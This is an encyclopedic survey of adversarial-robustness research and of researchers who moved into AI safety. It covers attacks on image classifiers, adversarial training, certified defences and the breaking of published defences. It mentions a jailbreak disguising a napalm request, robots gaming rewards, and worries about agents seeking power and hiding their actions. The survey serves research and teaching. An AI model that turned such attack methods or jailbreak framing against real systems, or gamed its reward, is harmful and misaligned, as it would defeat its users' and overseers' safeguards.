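# Researchers who moved from adversarial robustness into AI safety and alignment

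## What robustness research is and what it means to move into safety

Adversarial robustness research is the branch of machine learning that studies inputs built to make a model fail, and ways to defend models against them. The modern field dates from a discovery in 2013. Researchers have usually tested image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "tabby cat" to a picture. AI safety is a wider effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A minority of robustness researchers went on to build safety benchmarks, found safety organisations or lead safety teams at AI companies.

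### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often too slightly for people to see, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph of a tabby cat that Google's InceptionV3 classifier labels guacamole. It comes from *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by LabSix, a student-run group at MIT. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences, used a similar cat in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. The model in the talk labels the original photograph a tabby cat with 88% confidence and the altered one guacamole with 99% confidence, though the two look the same to a person. Carlini granted that nobody has a reason to turn cats into guacamole, but the example shows how badly an accurate model can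 behave when someone else picks the input.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep neural networks and named it. Their colleagues included Ian Goodfellow and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI. Given a picture and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network produce that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They used this method to make AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

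Adversarial changes to an image do far more damage than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for one, enlarged the changes somewhat, and fed the resulting images to the other, which misclassified 43% of them. With random noise of the same size, the error rate was 2.7%.

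The idea had precursors. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites work from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. It also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar optimisation attack in 2013. The roots in spam filtering help explain why many people in the field think of themselves as security researchers.

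### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the picture scores +0.5.

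An attacker now lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is two or three of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image, and nobody would notice. Each pixel shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But all 10,000 shifts go in the same direction, so the score falls by 1, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the picture "cat". On a picture of 100 pixels, the same attack would lower the score by 0.01.

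If the attacker instead chose the direction of each pixel's shift by coin toss, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the typical movement would be 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the deliberate one. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m and each pixel changes by ε, the score moves by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

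The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier but at best a rough intuition for deep networks, so it is less clear whether the same account explains them. The account assumes that a network behaves almost linearly between a picture and its adversarial version. That assumption failed a direct test reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), where the networks were markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception.

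### Threat models, training and proof

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In the standard threat model for images, the attacker knows everything about the network and wants it to give any wrong label. The attacker may add a perturbation d to the picture if the norm of d, a measure of its size, is at most ε. The most common norm is the largest change to any single pixel, for which ε is often 8/255.

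Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a goal for training. Write θ for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The aim is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+d,\ y)\right]$$

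The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing a given picture within the allowed range. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average of these losses low. The practical method for solving the two together is adversarial training, or training a model on the worst inputs an attack can find for it. The attack starts from a random point within the allowed range, takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and returns to the range whenever a step leaves it. The trainer then adjusts the weights using the resulting pictures and repeats the process.

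Under the formula, no allowed attack could succeed if the true maximum were small for every picture. In practice, the trainer has only the best perturbation that one attack found, and a better attack may exist.

A certified defence closes that gap with a proof that no allowed change to the input can alter the output. The proof is short for the toy classifier above. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so a change of ε per pixel moves the score by at most 100ε, and a score of 0.5 is safe for any ε below 0.005. Proof is much harder for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested calculating how far each layer can stretch a small change and multiplying the results. A small product guarantees safety, but a large one doesn't establish whether the network is safe. A later method, randomised smoothing, takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input, and NIST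 notes that it loses some accuracy.

Most published defences came without a proof, so someone had to test them. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. In the talk, Carlini described a paper from a leading security conference which had reported that its defended classifier became more accurate under attack. He reasoned that if steps in one direction helped the classifier, steps in the opposite direction should hurt it. He changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell from 92% without an attack to 5% under attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences and concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

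Researchers use the norm limit for convenience. In *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides of a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter point to results in which rotating and shifting a picture was enough to fool the best vision models, although such changes are large by any pixel norm. Resistance to small perturbations is therefore a minimum requirement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

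### Where robustness meets safety

Models can also fail when nobody is attacking them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that then receives a picture of a fish. In a separate brief on AI safety as a research field, CSET groups deliberate attacks and distribution shift under "robustness", one of its three areas of AI safety, but admits that the field's borders are fuzzy. Those borders are not much clearer now, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers topics from checking that a system works as specified to assessing the risk of losing control of one.

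Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. The link to robustness is easiest to see in chatbots. Developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to comply anyway. Carlini's examples include a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a childhood bedtime memory. A model that refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one is aligned on ordinary inputs but not on those an attacker chooses, much as the classifier is right about ordinary cats but wrong about altered ones. Red-teaming is the routine search for such inputs, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its failures before others do.

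Rando and colleagues give several reasons why jailbreaks are harder to study than altered pictures. Labeling a picture "guacamole" is an error only if it still shows a cat, so it makes sense to allow only small changes to the picture. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the question, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. And because text is made of separate words, attackers can't search for a jailbreak through small, gradual adjustments as they can with pixels.

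Carlini also argued that attackers are useful even to people who do not worry about them. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model will not do it by chance either. This holds only if the attacker has tried hard and skillfully. But a model that fails against an expert attacker may still behave well for nearly everyone else. The 2013 digit images, for example, were still classified correctly under heavy noise but misclassified after tiny deliberate changes.

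### What counts as a move

CSET classifies robustness as part of AI safety. By that classification, a researcher who spent 2018 perturbing images was already working in safety. Mądry and Kolter's slides could support the same reading, since they list security, safety and "ML alignment" as reasons to worry about brittle models. Under a stricter and more informative test, a robustness researcher has moved into safety when their main work or post is in AI safety, in the sense of preventing serious harm from AI systems. A single jailbreak paper does not meet that test, and neither does a job at an AI company on a team that does something else.

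Moving into safety can mean a change of topic, of employer or of belief about AI risk, and a person can make any one of these changes without the others. In 2020 Florian Tramèr was at Stanford and Carlini at Google, and both were attacking image defences. They wrote together about language models in the version of the *Position* paper published at a 2026 conference, by which time Tramèr was at ETH Zurich and Carlini at Anthropic. Both had changed topic and employer, Tramèr moving between universities and Carlini between AI developers. These moves don't show what either of them thinks about the risk of losing control of AI. The only evidence for that is what they say, and Carlini told the alignment researchers that they were listening to "a computer security person" who knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room.

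People arrived by three main routes. Some were already worried about AI risk and chose robustness as a way to work on it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues for this approach. It points out that even superhuman game-playing systems have turned out to be easy to exploit, and concludes that future systems probably will be too, in which case many alignment proposals would fail. For example, training one model on scores from a second model works only if the first can't fool the second.

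Others, including Carlini, came from computer security, where their job was to find ways to break systems, and language models gave them a new and much more widely used target. The remaining researchers came from mainstream machine learning. They had studied robustness as a question about optimisation or reliability, and organisations later recruited them to safety posts. Mądry and Kolter, who both later took safety roles at OpenAI, treated robustness in 2018 largely as a matter of building reliable models. Some careers fit two of these routes.

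Public records are good evidence for part of a researcher's move into safety. Papers list dates, topics and affiliations, announcements list posts, and talks and interviews sometimes include reasons. A stated reason shows how a person chose to explain a decision, but if they haven't given one, their job title isn't enough to infer it. Records also cover people who publish and speak in public better than those who took less public jobs.

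No record can show whether a safety team would have found someone equally good instead, or whether a researcher would have ended up on the same problems anyway. The second doubt is serious because, according to Rando and colleagues, the whole field of adversarial machine learning has shifted to language models. Someone who worked on images in 2018 and on chatbots in 2024 may have turned towards safety or may simply have followed the technology, and their list of publications would look much the same either way.

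## 2013 to 2018: robustness and safety researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI

Some robustness researchers were writing papers with safety researchers well before both groups studied language models. They met mostly at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and at OpenAI, founded in 2015. The connection between the two fields took a few years to form. Szegedy and colleagues presented their 2013 discovery as a puzzle about neural networks and made no argument about security or AI risk.

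### Robustness as a safety problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to turn worries about AI accidents into experiments that people could start at once. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dandelion Mané worked at Google Brain and John Schulman at OpenAI. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later founded a safety organisation, was at Stanford. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines often led to imprecise speculation, so they used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example.

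Two of the five problems Amodei and colleagues described involve robustness, and one of these is distribution shift. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might use them in an office, and a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. The researchers wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to perform well most of the time and to detect when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask a person.

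Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples as part of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Nobody can write down exactly what a clean office is, so a designer might train a neural network to score cleanliness and reward a cleaning robot according to that score. In looking for high scores, the robot may find any adversarial examples the network has, with no human attacker involved. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy, but it would not stop a robot from closing its eyes if its reward depended on seeing no mess.

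Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark wrote the post, and none of them had written the 2016 paper. They said adversarial examples showed that even simple systems already behaved in ways their designers did not intend, whereas people usually associate AI safety with controlling agents far more intelligent than humans.

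That is a good reason to study the problem, but a weaker reason to expect the solution to carry over, because a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon isn't pursuing a goal. The same group also studied agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues found in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* that tiny changes to the images a trained game-playing agent receives could sharply reduce its performance. In Pong, such a change could make the agent move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

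The OpenAI post also explained why defences kept failing. An attacker usually uses the model's gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change of a label's score, to find a small change to a picture that would raise the score of a wrong label. Some defences flatten the gradient so that it gives the attacker no useful direction, but the model's mistakes remain. The attacker can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original. The post ended by inviting people interested in the problem to consider joining OpenAI.

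People concerned with AI risk were also following this research. Krakovna (2017) reported on new attacks presented at a leading machine-learning conference in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

In the text of a later talk, Goodfellow (2018) recalled coining the term "adversarial examples" and preferred the OpenAI post's definition, which does not limit the size of the change to the input.

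### An attack anyone can see

Tom Brown, an engineer at Google Brain, helped design a conspicuous printed sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster (Brown, Mané and colleagues, *Adversarial Patch*, 2017). The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the banana.

An ordinary adversarial example fits one picture, while the patch has to work in scenes its designer has never seen. Write p for the patch, x for a picture, l for a location in it and t for a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. A(p, x, l, t) is the picture with the transformed patch pasted in, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

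$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

The best patch is the one that makes "toaster" most probable on average over many pictures, positions and transformations. Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, and so learns to detect the most conspicuous one. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, fooled the networks much less often.

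The patch worked on a phone app that the team had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Still, it showed that resistance to small perturbations was not enough to protect a model, since an attacker could use a large one. Such a visible attack could succeed because many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who noticed the sticker might take it for art.

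### What real attackers need

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) extended the point to papers that defended classifiers against small perturbations and justified the work as security. Justin Gilmer, who had worked on the patch, and Goodfellow were two of the five authors. Well over fifty recent papers used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that restriction, and distinguished five kinds of limit on what an attacker can submit.

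| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| Preserved content | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would accept as genuine | A disguised face that gets past both a camera and a guard |
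| Required content | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam or malware |
| No limit | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need a completely undetectable change, and could not find a convincing one. People who stream boxing matches illegally, for instance, crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Subtlety often helps attackers, who may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one or start from a different picture.

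The standard example in the literature was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary picture wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they made models less accurate on ordinary pictures. If a defence raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, for example, an attacker submitting random pictures would need 10 attempts on average instead of 20.

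The group tried two crude attacks on the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under its own rules. The first changed only background pixels, leaving the digit plainly readable, and the defence failed every time. The second drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It required no information about the network and caused an error after a median of six attempts. Mądry and colleagues had not designed the defence for such changes, so the results do not contradict their claims, but they do show how little protection carried over from one threat model to another.

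The small-perturbation rule was convenient because a barely changed picture keeps its label, so a computer can score an attack without asking a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-perturbation setting as a toy problem whose solution would generalise, but by 2018 the best solutions apparently did not. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give a reason other than security for working on small perturbations.

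Goodfellow disagreed with part of this, and the paper includes his separate view. His co-authors expected a classifier that makes mistakes on more of its possible inputs to be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He wanted developers to estimate how often an attacker would be present and choose a model accordingly. Suppose a defence loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains r points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

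$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

The threshold was 7.1% for one defence that Goodfellow had helped to develop. This figure applies to attackers who use one particular ten-step method, and a better attack would raise it. Goodfellow also considered small perturbations a useful subject for basic research that might later benefit security.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Gilmer and colleagues thanked Brown, Nicholas Carlini and Catherine Olsson for comments. Two months later those three, with Chiyuan Zhang, Goodfellow and Christiano, proposed a contest without the small-perturbation rule in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Christiano was by then at OpenAI and the others were at Google Brain. The six wanted models that never make a confident mistake, which they said would protect against accidents as well as attacks. The 2016 safety paper had proposed a similar goal,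 models that recognise their own poor performance.

The appendix includes a calculation of how much the usual rule leaves out. In a greyscale picture of 229 by 229 pixels, an attacker limited to changes of 16 brightness steps can give each pixel at most 32 of its 256 possible values. The allowed changes to one picture therefore cover at most (1/8)^52,441 of all possible pictures. This fraction exaggerates the practical gap because nearly all the excluded pictures are meaningless noise, but the rule also excludes every other photograph of a bird.

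The contest task was to tell a bird from a bicycle. People can do this reliably for any clear picture, and ordinary classifiers could do it perfectly on ordinary test photographs. It would be hard to write a program by hand that did it, so entrants would have to use machine learning. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives a bird riding a bicycle as an example of a picture that would be rejected. At least three human judges would examine each submitted picture, and all of them had to be certain of the answer. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture.

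A defender would submit a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, but a model could abstain on every picture an attacker sent. The model also had to withstand all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds, and its code and trained weights would be public.

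Attackers could make pictures by any method, including photography, 3D rendering and combining images, and each team could submit up to ten a day. A single picture would break a defence if every judge called it a bird and the model classified it as a bicycle with high confidence, or the reverse. The organisers would publish each week's attacks.

Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers had "staked" it by attaching a small reward for breaking it. The other half would go to the attackers. A team could also stake its own defence with its own money, which it would get back if nobody succeeded. Brown and colleagues had not yet decided the size of the prize pool, which mattered because 90 days without a successful attack would be impressive only if many skilled people had tried.

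The researchers began with a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. They knew that a few lines of code that added random noise and hid the model's confidence stopped both pixel attacks without making the model more reliable.

The leaderboard on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, shows quick progress. Each score is a model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about. Google Brain's best baseline scored 100% on clean pictures but 1.6% and 4% under the two pixel attacks. In January 2019 Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li scored at least 95% against every attack, and in December Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100%. The organisers wrote that they were checking the last entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

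The full contest seems never to have opened. The entry *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* in Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, lists the code under the funder Open Philanthropy and dates its last change to 17 September 2020. The project's page still describes the contest as in preparation. Defenders had beaten three known attacks, which the organisers regarded as a preliminary test, but nobody had collected the prize for surviving unknown ones.

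### Where the authors went

Olsson, Brown and Carlini all later went to Anthropic, an AI developer that describes safety as its purpose. The records suggest that Olsson, Brown and Christiano were already working on safety, or had decided to, and that robustness was one of several projects for them. They therefore do not seem to have come to safety through robustness, although their joint paper can give that impression.

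Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience, which she found solitary and slow, and worked as a software engineer at OpenAI before joining Goodfellow's team at Google Brain. She had chosen to work on AI safety before either job. In *PhD or programming?*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said that adversarial examples were evidence that models had not learned the concepts people hoped they had, and that developers would need to fix this if powerful systems were built in a similar way. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by slightly changing every pixel, but considered this a valuable toy problem for developing methods.

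Her employer's structure may also have mattered. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide Olsson wrote to accompany the interview, notes that Google AI had no "AI Safety" team but did research on robustness, interpretability and learning from human feedback. The guide recommends defences against adversarial examples among several subjects for engineers hoping to enter safety work. An engineer at Google who cared about safety could therefore work on robustness without changing their beliefs.

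According to Wiblin, the DeepMind robustness researcher Pushmeet Kohli thought that alignment and robustness problems arise throughout machine learning, which blurs the distinction between safety research and everything else. Wiblin summarised Kohli's view in a question to Christiano, which Bensinger reposted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*.

Brown had already worked on alignment when he made the patch. Earlier in 2017 he co-wrote *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* with Christiano, Amodei and others. Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed with Olsson, described the method. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. From a few hundred such choices, the system learns a reward that can teach the robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify by hand. The 2016 paper had described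 the risk that a learned reward of this kind could have adversarial examples.

Brown was then the lead author of the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists him with Amodei and Olah among the seven former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021. Olah describes the company on his home page, *Christopher Olah*, as a laboratory focused on the safety of large models. GPT-3 was a project to make language models more capable, so whether Brown moved into safety depends on how far one accepts Olah's description of Anthropic. Brown's collaboration with Amodei on human preferences is at least as plausible a link to Anthropic as his work on the patch.

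Christiano came to robustness from alignment, having helped write the 2016 agenda and the human-preferences paper before he joined the contest. In September 2026 he became a member of OpenAI's non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it rose to the occasion. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

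Christiano gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. The first was that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and their improvements could then speed up further research. He thought the first six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. The second was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. His statement does not mention adversarial examples, and its concern with reward is much closer to the alignment work he was doing before the contest.

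Goodfellow had the longest record in robustness of the four and did not take a safety position. He was at OpenAI in October 2016, according to his lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), and by 2018 he was leading Olsson's team at Google Brain. His name was on the OpenAI post that called adversarial examples a safety problem, and he had worked on the contest with Christiano. He evidently shared projects and some arguments with safety researchers without making safety his main work.

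## 2017 to 2020: laboratories that built and broke defences, and where their members went

While researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI argued about which attackers mattered, several university groups kept the rule that attackers could make only small changes to an input, and studied whether defences could work under it. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT and Zico Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon mostly built defences, as did Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley mostly broke them. Several people who later took safety jobs did their research training on this problem.

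### Training against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against an attack called projected gradient descent. They tried this training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The attacker could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

If one of the picture's values is 100, the attacker may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, such as 103. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error. It then moves every value by 2 in the direction that increases the error, regardless of the gradient's size. If the example value moves up three times, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the limit,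 so the attack sets it back to 108. This correction is the "projection". Training used seven such steps for each picture.

The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range, so projected gradient descent, which climbs the nearest one, might miss a much higher one elsewhere. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. From these results, they conjectured that a network able to resist projected gradient descent would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

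Two simpler versions failed. Networks trained against a one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that attack produces, but had no resistance to the longer attack. Small networks trained against the longer attack gave every picture the same label. A network needs more capacity to correctly classify a picture and all its slight variations than to classify the picture alone, so the group used a network ten times wider than the usual one.

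With ordinary training, the wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues described this result as far from satisfactory. Their network for handwritten digits did much better, with over 89% accuracy against their strongest attack. They published both networks and invited other people to break them.

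### Defences with a proof

The 45.8% figure is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang explained that relying on an attack is also a problem during training, because the optimiser can settle on weights that make that attack fail without stopping stronger ones. Training can instead minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which may overestimate that loss but never underestimates it.

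Two groups found such numbers at about the same time. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) worked with networks whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. As an attacker varies the picture, the network's possible final scores form an irregular shape that is very hard to search. Wong and Kolter enclosed this shape in a larger one that is easy to search.

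Suppose the attacker can push the input of one unit anywhere between −1 and 3. The graph of the unit's output is a bent line, flat at zero and then rising to 3. Wong and Kolter replaced the line with the triangle that has its corners at the line's two ends and its bend. The triangle contains every output the unit can produce, plus some it cannot (an input of 0 can now give anything up to 0.75). With a triangle for every unit, finding the worst final score becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. If the correct label wins even in that worst case, no attack within the limit can succeed. If it loses, the picture may still be safe, but the method cannot prove it.

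Solving a linear programme for every picture and every wrong label would have taken far too long. Wong and Kolter used a standard result from optimisation, that any valid solution to a related "dual" problem gives a guaranteed bound on the original. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution, which made the bound fast enough to compute during training. For handwritten digits, they trained a network whose error rate is provably below 5.8% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

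Raghunathan and her co-authors handled networks with a single hidden layer. They bounded how steeply the score can change anywhere in the allowed region. This is much like a classic hard problem in computer science, dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Semidefinite programming, a well-known approximation, gives an upper bound on the answer. Their certificate guaranteed at most 35% errors on the same digits with the same limit. Wong and Kolter attributed their own lower figure mainly to their deeper networks. With networks as small as the Stanford ones, their guaranteed error was still lower, but their ordinary error was higher. Later in 2018, the Stanford group's *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the approach to other networks built from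 the same kind of unit, including three trained without this certificate in mind.

None of this came close to working on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand categories. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter succeeded with randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method takes a vote over the network's outputs for noisy copies of a picture, and it doesn't need access to the network's internals. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this procedure, and Cohen and colleagues derived the exact guarantee.

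Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker's perturbation is shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64 for a vote of 90% to 10% and only 1.16 for a vote of 99% to 1%.

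This is because perturbing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest under a given shift, and R is the distance at which even that classifier reaches a tie. They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. A computer can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty.

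On ImageNet the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. No other certified defence worked at that scale. But a radius of 0.5 is small, allowing an attacker to change a single colour value by half its range, or a hundred values by about 13 steps out of 255. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4 steps, which is hard to see, amounts to a distance of about 6, and certified accuracy had already fallen to 12% at a radius of 3. Certified radii are typically still smaller than changes people cannot see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

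### Nine defences and then thirteen

The reputation of a defence with no proof of robustness depended on attacks that its own designers had run. High accuracy under those attacks could mean that the defence was strong or that the attacks were weak, so someone else had to find out which.

ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine uncertified defences whose designers reported resistance to an attacker with full knowledge of the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye of MIT and Carlini and Wagner of Berkeley tested all nine. They kept to the limits each paper had set for the attacker, so that nobody could blame a failure on changed limits. Six defences failed completely and one failed in part.

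All seven defences had the weakness that OpenAI's 2017 post had described, a gradient that is useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues named this "obfuscated gradients", identified three causes, and found a way around each.

Some defences put the picture through a step that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run that step normally, then treat it as if it left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. Other defences make random changes, so that a gradient computed once is misleading. The attacker then averages the gradient over many random draws. A third type runs a long internal optimisation before it classifies the picture, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows very large on its way back through the steps. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid those steps,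 or approximate them.

One of the randomised defences resized each picture and padded its edges by random amounts. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and written that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to zero.

Ian Goodfellow co-authored another of the seven, thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it was 80% accurate in its designers' tests and 30% accurate in the new ones. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that one.

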